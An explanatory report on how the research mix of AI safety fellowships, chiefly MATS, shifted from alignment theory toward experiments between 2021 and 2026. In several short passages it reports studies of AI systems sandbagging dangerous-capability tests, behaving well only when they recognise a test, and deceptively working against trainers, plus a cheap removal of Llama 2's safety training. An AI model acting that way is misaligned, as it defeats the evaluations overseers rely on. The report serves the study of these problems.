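# How the research mix of AI safety fellowships changed, 2021 to 2026

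## How AI safety fellowships work and how their research mix is measured

An AI safety fellowship is a program in which people new to the field spend a few months doing research under a mentor, an experienced researcher who sets the agenda and supervises them. AI safety research is the study of how advanced AI systems might cause serious harm and what could prevent it. Nonprofits and AI companies run the fellowships, most of which pay a stipend. The participants are called fellows (some programs have called them scholars), and all the fellows in one run of a program form a cohort.

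MATS (ML Alignment & Theory Scholars) is a nonprofit that brings fellows to Berkeley and London for ten to twelve weeks. The stipend for its winter 2027 cohort is $6,400 a month. MATS began in late 2021 and by January 2026 counted more than 500 fellows and more than 100 mentors (MATS, 2026).

AI Safety Camp runs online for three months at a time, with teams that form around projects team leads propose. For the 2026 edition, it asked leads to give at least ten hours a week and had no money for stipends when it invited proposals.

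Since 2022, PIBBSS, now called Principles of Intelligence, has recruited researchers from fields such as neuroscience, evolutionary biology and philosophy to apply their own disciplines to AI safety. Its first winter fellowship, scheduled to start in Cape Town in November 2026, lasts about three months, takes about 20 people and pays $3,000 a month.

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, launched the Anthropic Fellows Program in 2025 as a six-month pilot for 10 to 15 people. The program now lasts four months, and Anthropic says it has had more than 200 fellows since it began.

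A cohort's research mix, the share of its work that falls in each research area, matters mainly because it could influence the direction of the whole field. Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues warned in *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* that too many mentors with one style of research might have this effect by accident, since MATS then had about 60 fellows and the field had about 500 technical researchers.

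### From money to project

A program usually forms a cohort by raising money, choosing mentors, dividing the places among them, selecting fellows and settling the projects, in that order. MATS calls its version a "chain of trust", in which staff who are not experts in every branch of the field rely on advisors to judge mentors, on mentors to judge fellows, and often on fellows to pick projects. Any of these steps can change the research mix, but choosing mentors and dividing the places probably affect it most.

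Funding determines how many places a program can offer. In winter 2023-24, MATS could not afford all the fellows its mentors wanted, and cutting the stipend from $40 to $30 an hour made room for about 18 more. Funding can also affect research topics. Rocket and colleagues write that a cohort's funding depends partly on how enthusiastic funders are about its mentors, which gives a program some reason to consider funders' preferences before it selects anyone. AI Safety Camp operates on a smaller scale. For its twelfth edition, it asked small donors for up to $126,000 to cover basic costs, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a grantmaker, matched their donations. Anthropic funds its fellows itself and has them work on questions in line with its own research priorities.

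Choosing a mentor is nearly the same as choosing a research topic, because mentors bring their own agendas. At MATS, a stream consists of one mentor or a small group of mentors with a single agenda, plus their fellows. For winter 2024-25, 87 people applied to mentor and asked for 223 fellows in total, when MATS expected to take 80. Twelve outside advisors scored the mentor applicants from 1 to 10, mostly within their own specialties. As a rule of thumb, MATS accepted everyone who scored 7 or more, plus some applicants between 5 and 7 who would make the research more varied. Selecting from that middle group was the staff's clearest chance to adjust the research mix deliberately.

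People disagree about how much freedom a program has at this stage. Akash, a commenter who works on AI policy, argued to MATS in 2024 that its fellows' interests resulted from its own mentor pool and selection process, and that it gave interpretability too much weight and governance too little. MATS replied that it had been approaching governance researchers since winter 2022-23, that few had agreed to mentor, and that the supply of such mentors was a limiting factor. Akash is right that fellows' interests are not fixed. But a program can only choose among the people willing to mentor, and a shift in the mix may reflect who applied as much as what the staff wanted.

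The research mix can change even when the mentors stay the same, because it also depends on how many fellows each mentor gets. In winter 2023-24, MATS allocated fellows by considering how much one more would add under each mentor, up to the maximum that mentor would accept. An experienced mentor might get a fourth fellow before a new mentor got a first, but the new mentor might get one before the experienced mentor got an eighth. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, had ten fellows that winter, far more than most mentors.

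Most places already belong to a stream by the time fellows apply, so selection mainly determines who does the work and has less effect on the subjects studied. MATS applicants now apply first to tracks, which are groups of streams on similar subjects, and then to particular streams. According to MATS, the streams run their own tests and interviews after a central review and before anyone gets an offer. Some places can still move between subjects at this stage. In winter 2024-25, several mentors took fewer fellows than MATS had offered them, and MATS gave the spare places to other mentors. Selection has more effect on the subject at PIBBSS, because fellows also find a mentor and develop a project during the interviews.

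Who chooses a fellow's project varies widely, even within one program. MATS's *Autumn 2026* describes a cybersecurity stream whose mentors assign the direction and a biosecurity stream whose fellows have wide latitude to propose their own topic. Other mentors offer a short list. In the stream that Anthropic's researchers run within MATS, mentors pitch projects and fellows get about a week to try them out before stating their preferences. In winter 2023-24, mentors most commonly shaped the fellow's project without dictating it. The choice of project therefore usually changes the work done within a research area, not the balance between areas. The Anthropic stream is an exception because it covers topics from the inner workings of models to security and the welfare of AI systems, so its mix could change from one cohort to the next even if its mentors stayed the same.

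AI Safety Camp works in the opposite order, starting with a project proposed by a would-be lead. The organisers help improve the proposal and then judge the improved version, and the lead picks a team. The research mix therefore depends first on what people propose, and the organisers influence it mainly by accepting or rejecting projects.

### The research areas

The table defines the research areas that recur in the programs' figures. The example questions on interpretability, evaluations, oversight and governance are based on projects from the 2026 AI Safety Camp.

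| Area | What researchers study | Example question |
|---|---|---|
| Agent foundations | What agents, goals and trust between agents are, by way of mathematics and philosophy | Can an agent be sure that a more capable successor will keep its goals? |
| Interpretability | What goes on inside a trained model | Which internal steps does a language model go through when it does arithmetic? |
| Evaluations | What models can do or tend to do, through tests and demonstrations | Do AI agents collude when they compete in a simulated market? |
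| Oversight and control | How to supervise AI systems and limit the harm they can do | Can a weaker, trusted model still check a stronger one as the gap between them grows? |
| Governance | The laws, institutions and agreements that could steer AI development | How could a regulator run a market in permits for training very large models if companies may misreport? |
| Ideas from other disciplines | AI safety problems, with concepts or methods from elsewhere | What does evolutionary biology suggest about how a system's goals change during training? |

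These areas overlap. Empirical machine-learning work, which is any research that runs experiments on trained models, includes evaluations, most interpretability and most of oversight and control. Mechanistic interpretability looks for the exact internal mechanisms behind a model's behaviour. The last row of the table is defined by where an idea comes from rather than its topic, so a neuroscientist's project on the internals of a language model could go in two rows.

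Agent foundations is especially hard to measure because MATS did not count it separately. Its figures for winter 2024-25 have an "agency" track, which MATS defined as modelling ideal agents, how they interact and how some can be aligned with others. In practice the track combined agent foundations with cooperative AI (how AI systems with different aims can work together), value learning (how a system can learn what people want) and a theory of how training forms a system's values. The share for agent foundations is therefore at most the agency share, and could be much lower.

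### What fellows studied and what they work on

The disciplinary composition of a cohort can mean what the fellows studied or what they are working on now, and the two can differ widely. A physicist who spends the fellowship studying the internals of a language model belongs to physics by training background and to interpretability by research area. Such moves are common. Anthropic says that many senior machine learning researchers began as physicists, mathematicians, neuroscientists or software engineers.

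The programs mostly report numbers on research area. Rocket and colleagues describe the education of the winter 2023-24 fellows by level, but not by subject: 28% had a PhD or were working toward one, 30% had or were taking a master's degree, and 38% had at most a bachelor's degree or were still in college. In an earlier reply to readers' questions, MATS said that about 10% of fellows were postdoctoral researchers, which is also a measure of seniority.

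Programs that name fellows' subjects seldom give the share from each. MATS reports that many successful fellows come from mathematics, physics, policy research and security studies, and Anthropic's similar list includes cybersecurity and computer science. MATS's *Strategy and Forecasting* welcomes applicants from economics, biology and public health, among others, but this doesn't show which fields its fellows came from. PIBBSS's lists of fields are more informative because it recruits by training background.

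Trends in the research mix therefore show changes in what fellows work on. If the share of agent foundations falls, a smaller proportion of fellows are working on it. Fellowships may still be admitting just as many mathematicians and philosophers, with more of them running experiments on language models instead.

### What to count

Suppose a program has one interpretability mentor with ten fellows and four theory mentors with one fellow each. Interpretability then has one of the five mentors and ten of the fourteen fellows. Suppose also that the interpretability fellows work in pairs while each theory fellow works alone.

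| Unit | Interpretability | Theory | Interpretability share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentors | 1 | 4 | 20% |
| Projects | 5 | 4 | 56% |
| Fellows | 10 | 4 | 71% |

All three percentages are correct and describe the same cohort. The choice of unit can also hide a trend or create a false one. If each theory mentor takes two fellows the next year, interpretability drops from 71% to 56% of fellows but stays at 20% of mentors. Comparing the first year's mentors with the second year's fellows would make it look as if interpretability had nearly tripled.

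Real cohorts show smaller gaps of this kind. In winter 2024-25, governance had 16% of MATS's mentors and 10% of its fellows. Nanda commented to MATS that the number of fellows is a much better indicator of where a program's resources go than the number of mentors. That seems right for most purposes. A list of mentors is still useful when nothing else is public, and it shows which agendas a program was willing to back.

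Counting fellows also measures the research mix only indirectly. MATS sorted its winter 2024-25 fellows by their mentor's track, so a fellow who worked in another area still counted under the mentor's. MATS warned that the tracks were coarse and might not fit every mentor. Some published shares are also plans, such as those MATS gave for summer 2024 before that cohort had done its research.

Talks and posters reflect fellows' work more directly, but programs change how they use them. Interpretability made up 52% of the ten-minute talks MATS fellows gave at the end of winter 2023-24, compared with 44% of fellows' research by MATS's other count. In summer 2025, MATS held ten spotlight talks and a poster session for all the projects, so a tally of talks from that cohort would cover only a small selection. The research mix could also be measured by the time fellows spend on each area. Most MATS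 fellows stay for an extension of six to twelve months. MATS estimates that extensions account for about 60% of all the time fellows spend in the program, but figures for the opening weeks exclude them.

Outsiders have mostly had to rely on public listings. For *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships* (December 2026), Garg collected the projects and mentor streams advertised by four fellowships, MATS, AI Safety Camp, SPAR and Pivotal, and tagged each with research themes. Using the same tags for every program makes them easier to compare, but a stream with ten places counts the same as a stream with one unless the researcher weights the counts.

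Changes in track labels make it hard to compare the research mix over time. In winter 2024-25, MATS had five tracks: oversight and control, evaluations, interpretability, governance and strategy, and agency. For winter 2027 it has seven, and MATS's *Find your fit in AI safety research* puts interpretability, control and evaluations together under "Empirical". Comparing interpretability's share with its 2024 share therefore requires classifying the new streams one by one. The new tracks also overlap. Four of the six streams under "Theory" also appear under "Empirical", so theory could count as six streams or only two, depending on where those four are placed.

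## MATS from 2021 to summer 2023: alignment theory gives way to experiments

MATS was originally meant to train theorists. In late 2021 the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI), a university group concerned with threats to humanity's survival, ran a paid six-week trial of the ML Alignment Theory Scholars (MATS) program. Alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. The organisers used "alignment theory" to mean reasoning about that problem from first principles rather than running experiments.

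The trial had one mentor, Evan Hubinger, then a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit known for mathematical work on agents. The organisers found candidates by asking discussion leaders on an introductory AI safety course for recommendations. The recruits spent ten hours a week on Hubinger's reading list, and each then explained and extended a piece of earlier research from a set Hubinger had chosen. Hubinger judged the results and decided who would go on to two months of original research. The problems for that stage also came from Hubinger's list, so the research mix of the first cohort, winter 2021-22 (1.0), was in effect one researcher's view of what mattered. Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work now called Coefficient Giving, recommended three grants totalling $195,000 for the project.

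### From one mentor to seventeen

The organisers soon wanted to support more than one approach. *SERI ML Alignment Theory Scholars Program 2022* (2022), the call for applications to the summer 2022 cohort (2.0), described a field with no settled paradigm. The organisers promised to back many agendas to "decorrelate failure", so that if one approach turned out to be hopeless, the others might still work. They described mentors' time as the limiting constraint, offered to fit the program around mentors' wishes, and preferred new fellows to spend their first months on a mentor's agenda instead of their own.

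The call named six mentors, and MATS's *Summer 2022* gives a final count of seven mentors and 31 fellows. Much of the fellows' writing was still theoretical. Several posts discussed Hubinger's ideas about what goals training would produce in a language model. Johannes Treutlein, a fellow in Hubinger's stream, helped write a long analysis of how people might safely use AI systems that only make predictions. According to MATS's *Johannes Treutlein*, a follow-up paper studied mathematically how to reward a forecaster for honesty when the forecast itself can change the outcome.

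Winter 2022-23 (3.0) was nearly twice as large, with 58 fellows and 17 mentors, and was the high point for theory. *SERI MATS Program* (2022), the announcement for that cohort, named Nate Soares of MIRI, Andrew Critch, Stuart Armstrong and Vanessa Kosoy, among others. Kosoy's stream was among the most mathematical. MATS's *Agent Foundations* describes its aim as defining general intelligence and alignment formally, using computational learning theory and algorithmic information theory, and perhaps building agents that are provably aligned. Applicants could also propose research outside the mentors' agendas, though the organisers warned that this route would probably be more selective.

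The table sorts the mentors of all four cohorts by research area. The summer 2022 column lists only the six mentors the organisers announced. The winter column lists the 17 announced names plus Lee Sharkey, whom MATS later described as returning from that cohort. Since MATS counts 17 mentors for the winter, at least one of these 18 did not take part.

| Area | Winter 2021-22 (1.0) | Summer 2022 (2.0) | Winter 2022-23 (3.0) | Summer 2023 (4.0) |
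|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent foundations | – | John Wentworth | Andrew Critch, Vivek Hebbar, Vanessa Kosoy, Nate Soares, John Wentworth | Vivek Hebbar, John Wentworth |
| Value learning, value formation, cooperative AI | – | Stuart Armstrong | Stuart Armstrong, Jesse Clifton, Rebecca Gorman, Quintin Pope | Jesse Clifton |
| Deceptive alignment | Evan Hubinger | Evan Hubinger | Evan Hubinger | Evan Hubinger |
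| Simulator theory and cyborgism | – | – | – | Janus, Nicholas Kees Dupuis |
| Interpretability | – | – | Neel Nanda, Lee Sharkey, Alex Turner | Neel Nanda, Lee Sharkey, Alex Turner |
| Evaluations and demonstrations | – | Beth Barnes | Beth Barnes, Owain Evans, Dan Hendrycks | Owain Evans, Dan Hendrycks, Jeffrey Ladish |
| Oversight and control | – | – | – | Ethan Perez |
| Not placed | – | Leo Gao, Alex Gray | Victoria Krakovna, Richard Ngo | Victoria Krakovna, Claudia Shi |

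Most of these placements are judgements based on the papers that fellows wrote with each mentor or, failing that, on what the mentor is best known for. Turner is the hardest to place. Turner and Pope had both worked on a theory of how training forms a system's values, which would put Turner in the second row, but Turner's fellows studied the internals of trained networks. Hendrycks's fellows built tests of model behaviour and also contributed to a major interpretability paper. Hubinger has a separate row because the kind of work done in that stream changed over time.

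In this table, the first two rows account for 9 of 18 mentors in winter 2022-23 and 3 of 15 the next summer. Moving Turner into those rows makes it 10 and 4. Counting Hubinger, Janus and Kees Dupuis as theorists too, but leaving Turner where the table has him, gives a smaller fall, from 10 of 18 to 6 of 15. Theory's share fell on every count, mainly because mentors left. Six of the eight mentors who were announced for the winter but absent in the summer came from the first two rows, and none of the five newcomers belongs in those rows.

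### Experiments inside the theory streams

The list of mentors shows only part of the change, because some fellows of theoretically minded mentors were already running experiments. MATS's *Winter 2023* has eight papers by fellows of the winter 2022-23 cohort, and all but Treutlein's work on honest forecasts report experiments on trained models. Papers are a biased sample, since theorists often publish on forums instead. When MATS surveyed alumni of its first four cohorts in 2024, the most common kind of publication was a post on LessWrong, the forum where much alignment theory appears. Even so, seven out of eight is a high share for a cohort in which about half the mentors were theorists.

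Hubinger's stream is the clearest example. In the pilot, its members rewrote theoretical essays. By winter 2022-23 it included Marius Hobbhahn and Jesse Hoogland. Hobbhahn published work on mechanistic interpretability and went on to found Apollo Research. Hoogland became interested in how AI systems develop during training and later co-founded Timaeus to study it. In summer 2023 Nina Panickssery, also in the stream, worked on steering Meta's language model Llama 2 by adding vectors to its internal activity. Hubinger moved toward experiments too. MATS's *Deceptive Alignment* records the move from MIRI to Anthropic, where Hubinger leads work on "model organisms", models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave so that they can study the result. The question was still largely whether training could produce a model that secretly works against its trainers, but by 2023 language models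 were good enough for researchers to test this experimentally.

Turner's stream changed in a similar way. Its fellows found eleven channels in a maze-solving network that tracked the goal's location, and by editing those channels they could partly control where the network went. They were using experiments to study how a trained system represents goals, which had been a topic for theorists.

Fellows also organised their own study groups during the winter, on subjects including mechanistic interpretability. All of this could have happened without MATS deciding to favour experiments.

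### Summer 2023

*MATS Summer 2023 Retrospective* (Rocket, Gil and colleagues, 2023) gives the fullest account of the next cohort, summer 2023 (4.0). Of 461 applicants, 69 got into a four-week remote training phase, and 60 continued to eight weeks of research, 50 of them in person. The 15 mentors had a dozen research agendas between them, and ten of the mentors had returned from the winter cohort. Of the fellows, 37% had at most a bachelor's degree, 40% had or were taking a master's, and 23% had or were taking a PhD.

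Mentors ran admissions and set their own tests, which differed as much as their research did. One asked applicants to write a set of questions that would lead a language model to give friendly but wrong answers. Another asked for about ten hours' work on a small open problem in mechanistic interpretability. A third asked whether the Bayesian expected utility maximiser, a textbook ideal of rational choice, is the right description of a powerful intelligence in general. Mentors' acceptance rates ranged from 0% to 31%. The mentor who accepted nobody found no application good enough, so one person's standards could remove a stream from the cohort. Two mentors made further cuts after the training phase, based mainly on a short research sprint, and these cuts account for most of the nine people who did not continue.

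Fellows had more say once the research began. About a quarter reported total creative control over their direction, another quarter chose a project from a list or were assigned one, and the rest were in between.

The fellows gave ten-minute talks at the end of the eight weeks, and the well-known figures for this cohort come from those talks. A third of the projects involved evaluations or demonstrations, and a fifth involved mechanistic interpretability. Both shares are approximate because some projects counted in more than one category and not every fellow's work featured in a talk.

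The papers collected in MATS's *Summer 2023* show what the labels meant in practice. Ladish's fellows removed the safety training from Llama 2 for less than $200, after which the largest version refused only about 1% of harmful requests on two standard tests. Evans's fellows trained models on a written description of a test, without any examples, and found that the models could then pass it. This matters because a model that recognises a safety test could behave well only while it is being tested. In interpretability, fellows working with Sharkey used sparse autoencoders, small networks that separate a model's internal activity into features, and the resulting features were easier to interpret than those from earlier methods. Two of Nanda's fellows found that language models represent whether a text is positive or negative largely along a single internal direction.

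Theoretical work continued. Wentworth and Hebbar each still ran an agent foundations stream, and one of the dozen agendas, "consequentialist cognition and deep constraints", was almost certainly Hebbar's. Clifton's fellows worked on cooperative AI and how conflict between AI systems could cause suffering on a vast scale.

The most unusual streams were new. In one, Janus, a pseudonymous researcher, and Kees Dupuis worked on simulator theory and cyborgism. Simulator theory treats a language model as something that can play many characters, instead of as one agent with one set of goals. Cyborgism is the attempt to speed up alignment research by having people think together with such models, especially "base" models, which have not been trained as assistants. The idea got some attention outside its own stream, as one of the nine workshops open to the cohort was on exploring base models with Loom,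 a tool for branching a model's text in many directions.

### Had MATS become too narrow?

A reader of the retrospective thought the project shares looked bad for a program that claimed to back a broad portfolio. The reader worried that MATS had drifted towards work with quick feedback and easily judged results, and away from more speculative and neglected agendas. The reader called this "Goodharting", after Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one when people aim at it. When another commenter asked what shares would look right, the reader was unsure but suggested perhaps half as much or less, especially for evaluations.

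Ryan Kidd, one of MATS's directors, rejected the charge. Kidd wrote that MATS was then mainly a program for "prosaic" alignment, meaning the alignment of systems built with present-day machine learning, so most of its research should be prosaic. Kidd thought projects that often "touch reality" usually had the highest expected value. MATS also supported speculative agendas, both as a hedge and for their "exploration value", because one of them might change how the field thinks. Kidd pointed to agent foundations, simulator theory, cooperative AI, cyborgism and activation engineering, the steering technique that Turner's stream helped pioneer. Kidd conceded that funders' preferences had some influence on the choice of mentors, and said MATS had turned down only about two people who offered to mentor.

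The reader has a case about concentration. Interpretability and evaluations made up a third and a fifth of projects, or 53% together if no project was counted twice, compared with about 27% under the reader's preferred shares. Kidd's five agendas all existed, but each had only one or two mentors. It is less clear whether the projects were more concentrated than the mentor list. Interpretability and evaluations had 6 of the 15 mentors in the table, or 40%, which suggests that the fellows' choices or the way places were divided among mentors shifted the cohort further toward those two fields. But if Krakovna and Shi, the two mentors who are hard to classify, both belong under evaluations, the mentor share rises to 53%, the same as the project share.

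Goodharting is also a claim about causes, and Kidd's remark about refusals is important evidence on that point. If MATS took 15 mentors and turned down about two, it accepted nearly nine in ten, so staff can't have narrowed the list much by rejecting people. At most about two of the eight missing winter mentors could have offered to return and been refused. The others presumably didn't offer, or had never mentored in the winter at all. Consistent with this, Kosoy was absent in summer 2023 but returned for winter 2023-24 with an agent foundations stream, joining at the last moment for logistical reasons.

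The remark is weaker evidence than it seems, though, because it covers only people who filled in a form to say they were interested, and Kidd acknowledged that MATS's outreach could have been better. Who hears of a program, and who thinks it is for people like them, depends on what the program already looks like. MATS's executive team also decided how many fellows each mentor got, and the program was short of money that summer. A theory stream could stay in the program with one or two fellows while an interpretability stream got many more.

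Fellows also faced pressures that neither side of the exchange mentioned. Halfway through the summer, each had to submit a research plan with specific, measurable goals. Admission to the four-month extension depended partly on graders' scores for these plans and partly on outside funding, usually from the grantmakers Open Philanthropy or the Long-Term Future Fund. At the end of the program, three quarters of fellows believed their publication record was an obstacle to a career in alignment. An ambitious fellow therefore had good reason to choose an experiment that would work in eight weeks over a theory that might take years. Some mentors told fellows to care less about output and more about developing judgement. Still, these pressures seem a more likely cause of the Goodharting the reader raised than any bias in the choice of mentors.

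Kidd's other argument, that a program for prosaic alignment should mostly do prosaic research, is reasonable, but it assumes that MATS was a program for prosaic alignment, which was itself the change. In late 2021 the organisers had defined the program by contrast with experiments, and in 2022 they had justified a wide spread of agendas by saying that the field didn't know which would work. By autumn 2023 they favoured one approach and kept others as hedges. They had even renamed the program ML Alignment *&* Theory Scholars, so that theory was no longer the only thing on offer. There were good reasons to change course, above all that language models had become good enough to experiment on. Kidd gave a reason of this sort in the point about touching reality, but didn't argue that it justified this particular balance. MATS moved further in the same direction the following winter, when just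 over half of all talks covered interpretability.

### MIRI changes direction

MIRI was the obvious employer for fellows who wanted a career in agent foundations. Thomas Larsen is the best-documented example. Larsen had been studying infra-Bayesianism, mostly out of a liking for mathematics. It is a mathematical theory of how an agent should reason when it can't describe the world exactly. Larsen then joined two MATS cohorts, with Wentworth in summer 2022 and Soares that winter, and took a job at MIRI continuing the same work. According to MATS's *Launch your career in AI alignment & security*, Larsen later left to found the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy organisation, and now works at the AI Futures Project, which forecasts how AI will develop.

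MIRI made a similar change in early 2024, when it announced that it would put policy and public communication ahead of technical research. That year it also parted with its agent foundations team. At least one MATS alumnus was working with that team when MATS surveyed its alumni in the first half of 2024, and described the work as "prosaic agent foundations". MIRI's change came too late to explain Larsen's departure, and it can't easily explain why theory mentors were scarce at MATS in summer 2023 either. But Soares's absence that summer may reflect the same loss of confidence in technical work.

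The change did affect the route from a theory stream to a job. MIRI still hires from MATS, but for different work. Naci Cankaya, a physicist by training, studied AI hardware with Mauricio Baker at MATS. Cankaya now works at MIRI on ways to verify how countries and companies develop and use AI, so that they could check each other's compliance with an agreement to limit it.

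## MATS from winter 2023-24 to winter 2024-25: cutting back interpretability

Mechanistic interpretability featured in a fifth of MATS's closing talks in summer 2023 and 37% the following winter. By spring 2024, MATS thought this share was too high. Over the next two cohorts, it cut interpretability's share of fellows roughly in half, and it brought in a panel of outside advisors to help choose mentors.

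Winter 2023-24 (5.0) had 63 fellows. Rocket and colleagues give the number of mentors as 20 in one passage but name 23 in another, perhaps because the first figure counts the four mentors at New York University's Alignment Research Group, who took on fellows as a team, as one. Only seven of the 23 had mentored at MATS before.

In the discussion below the retrospective, Kidd sorted the fellows by research area. Of the 63 fellows, 44% worked on interpretability, 18% on evaluations and demonstrations, 17% on oversight and control, 8% on agent foundations, and 3% on formal verification, which tries to prove mathematically that a system will behave safely. Kidd described the cohort as MATS's most empirical.

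The papers MATS lists for the cohort show the range of its research. Jacob Dunefsky and Philippe Chlenski, working with Nanda, replaced parts of a language model with larger components in which only a few units are active at once, which makes it easier to trace how the model reaches an answer. Niels uit de Bos tested three published explanations of how models carry out particular tasks, and two failed even on ordinary examples of those tasks. In work on evaluations, Teun van der Weij and Felix Hofstätter showed that language models can deliberately do badly on tests of dangerous abilities while doing well on harmless ones. In theoretical work, Ali Cataltepe and Kosoy used category theory, an abstract branch of mathematics, to find compact descriptions of the environments an agent might have to learn about.

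### Why one cohort has three interpretability shares

The retrospective also reports that 52% of talks featured interpretability and 37% featured mechanistic interpretability, a narrower subject. The other interpretability talks, about 15% of the total, presumably covered approaches such as concept-based interpretability, which looks for where a model represents an idea like honesty without working out the exact mechanism.

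The gap between interpretability's 44% of fellows and its 52% of talks is harder to explain. A likely reason is that a talk could "feature" interpretability while mainly being about something else, whereas Kidd seems to have put each fellow in a single area. Joint talks by interpretability fellows can't explain the gap. Nanda's ten fellows worked in pairs, and if each pair gave one talk, interpretability would have a smaller share of talks than of fellows.

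Work by Turner's fellows shows how this could happen. They developed gradient routing, which trains a network so that a particular ability ends up in a chosen part of it. They presented the method as a way to make networks easier to interpret, remove unwanted abilities and help with oversight. A talk on gradient routing would feature interpretability whichever area Kidd put the speakers in.

The 44% figure is the best one to compare with later cohorts, because MATS later reported fellows by area. For summer 2023, when MATS counted talks, the figure to compare is 37%.

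### How interpretability grew so large

MATS's executive team chose the winter mentors from people who had submitted an expression-of-interest form. The team considered how much each agenda might reduce the risk of catastrophe, what trusted experts thought of it, and whether it could change how the field thinks if current approaches failed. It also considered each person's experience, what they would otherwise do with their time, and how supporting them would affect the wider field. Rocket and colleagues knew that a mentor's value depends on who else is in the cohort, and they wanted a diverse set of research bets, but nearly half the fellows ended up in one area.

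Some of this may have been bad luck. When MATS invited applications in October 2023, its 17 listed mentors included Evans, Perez and Buck Shlegeris, who works on AI control. None of the three is among the 23 mentors that Rocket and colleagues name. All three had also agreed to mentor for the Astra Fellowship, which Constellation, an AI safety office in Berkeley, ran that winter. Kidd pointed out the overlap in a comment on *Apply to the Constellation Visiting Researcher Program and Astra Fellowship* (2023). They probably chose Astra, though Hubinger, who had also signed up for both, did mentor at MATS.

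Evans worked on evaluations, and Perez and Shlegeris on oversight and control, so MATS lost mentors in areas it would soon want to expand. Nine people not on the October list joined instead. At least three of them, Hoogland, Daniel Murfet and Jessica Rumbelow, studied how trained networks work or how their internal structure develops.

The size of Nanda's stream also mattered, since its ten fellows made up more than a third of the cohort's interpretability fellows. Nanda had first trained 30 people remotely for a month, so another 20 people spent that month on mechanistic interpretability but don't appear in the cohort's figures.

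Rocket and colleagues had reason to worry about steering the field by accident. The 28 interpretability fellows alone equalled almost 6% of the field's roughly 500 technical researchers, and MATS ran two cohorts a year. Not all the fellows were new to AI safety, and some would leave it, but several cohorts with the same mix could noticeably change what the field worked on.

### Summer 2024: a smaller share of a larger cohort

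Rocket and colleagues announced that MATS would reduce mechanistic interpretability in its next cohort and increase evaluations, control and scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems that may be more capable than their supervisors. A reader then noticed that the mentor list for summer 2024 (MATS 6.0) still had many interpretability researchers, and asked whether the change had happened yet.

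Kidd replied with targets that would cut interpretability from 44% to 35% of fellows' research and raise oversight and control from 17% to 27%. Evaluations would go from 18% to 17%, instead of increasing as previously planned. Kidd said the targets reflected both MATS's priorities and the mentors available. Interpretability was still the most popular area among applicants and prospective mentors.

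The plan cut interpretability's share mostly by expanding other areas, without cutting the number of people doing interpretability. MATS supported about 90 fellows that summer, and 35% of 90 is about 32, slightly more than the 28 of the previous winter. Mechanistic interpretability researchers also became a smaller share of the mentors while growing in number. One summer mentor counted 11 of them among the 39 mentors (28%), compared with about 8 of 23 (35%) in the winter.

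Interpretability, evaluations, and oversight and control together made up 79% of both the winter cohort and the summer plan, which left 21% for everything else. MATS had no governance mentors in the winter and at least four in the summer. If it met its targets, interpretability's lost share went to oversight and control, while governance fellows took up part of the 21%, leaving a smaller share for agent foundations, cooperative AI and formal verification combined. The number of people in those three areas may not have fallen, because 21% of the larger summer cohort was about 19 people, compared with 13 in the winter.

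An experiment by Jiaxin Wen, a summer fellow, and colleagues shows why oversight was attracting more interest. Language models are commonly trained on people's judgements of their answers, and the experiment gave people a few minutes to check a model's work before and after this training. The training didn't make the model better at the tasks, but it made people more likely to accept wrong answers. The rate of such mistakes rose by 24% for questions about a text and 18% for programming.

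### The advisors

For winter 2024-25 (7.0), 87 people applied to be mentors, and together they wanted nearly three times as many fellows as the 80 MATS expected to take. Money was less of a constraint than it had been a year earlier, and choosing among mentors had become the harder problem. MATS told fellowship applicants that it had enough money for that cohort.

MATS began with a list of about 100 possible advisors, narrowed it to about 30 and invited them all. Twelve were available. They came from safety nonprofits, AI companies' safety teams, policy think tanks and grantmakers, and most worked in more than one field:

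| Field | Advisors, out of 12 |
|---|---|
| Control and red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses) | 6 |
| Interpretability | 6 |
| Evaluations and demonstrations | 5 |
| Governance, national security or information security | 5 |
| Scalable oversight | 3 |
| Cooperative AI | 2 |
| Value alignment | 2 |
| Agent foundations | 1 |

Each advisor who scored an applicant could also say how confident they were in the score and suggest a minimum and an ideal number of fellows. Advisors also declared conflicts of interest. The median applicant had four reviewers, and all but one had at least three. MATS usually accepted applicants who averaged at least 7 out of 10, and it chose among those between 5 and 7 partly to correct for any bias in its panel. It also made exceptions, such as accepting one late applicant because they were very prominent in the field.

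The panel was well equipped to judge interpretability and control, but it had only one specialist in agent foundations. Nearly every applicant had at least three reviewers, so most of the scores for an agent foundations mentor probably came from people in other fields. MATS tried to compensate by giving particular attention to specialists' scores when it chose mentors for neglected areas. That helps if outsiders undervalue the work, but in agent foundations it meant that one person's opinion could count for a great deal.

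### Which mentors got in

The table combines MATS's counts of applicants, accepted mentors and fellows. The acceptance rates and fellows per mentor follow from those counts. The applicant counts add up to 86, one fewer than MATS's total.

| Track | Applicants | Accepted | Acceptance rate | Fellows | Fellows per mentor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight and control | 18 | 11 | 61% | 24 | 2.2 |
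| Evaluations | 14 | 8 | 57% | 17 | 2.1 |
| Interpretability | 24 | 7 | 29% | 18 | 2.6 |
| Governance | 15 | 6 | 40% | 8 | 1.3 |
| Agency | 15 | 6 | 40% | 10 | 1.7 |
| All | 86 | 38 | 44% | 77 | 2.0 |

Interpretability had the most mentor applicants and by far the lowest acceptance rate. Applicants in oversight and control were about twice as likely to be accepted as those in interpretability. At the overall rate of 44%, MATS would have accepted ten or eleven interpretability mentors instead of seven.

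This was at least partly deliberate, since MATS states in its later summary of the cohort that it chose to reduce interpretability and increase evaluations and oversight and control. It's less clear how much the advisors' scores contributed. If MATS kept to its rule of thumb, few or none of the 17 rejected interpretability applicants can have averaged 7 or more. Either the advisors scored them lower than applicants in other tracks, or many averaged between 5 and 7 and MATS preferred applicants from other tracks. It seems unlikely that the panel was biased against interpretability, since half its members worked on the subject. Scores by track would settle the matter, but MATS has not published them.

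The agency track's 40% acceptance rate was higher than one might expect given the makeup of the panel. It was close to the average and well above interpretability's. But the track also covered cooperative AI and value learning, which had more specialists on the panel, so the rate for agent foundations applicants alone may have been higher or lower.

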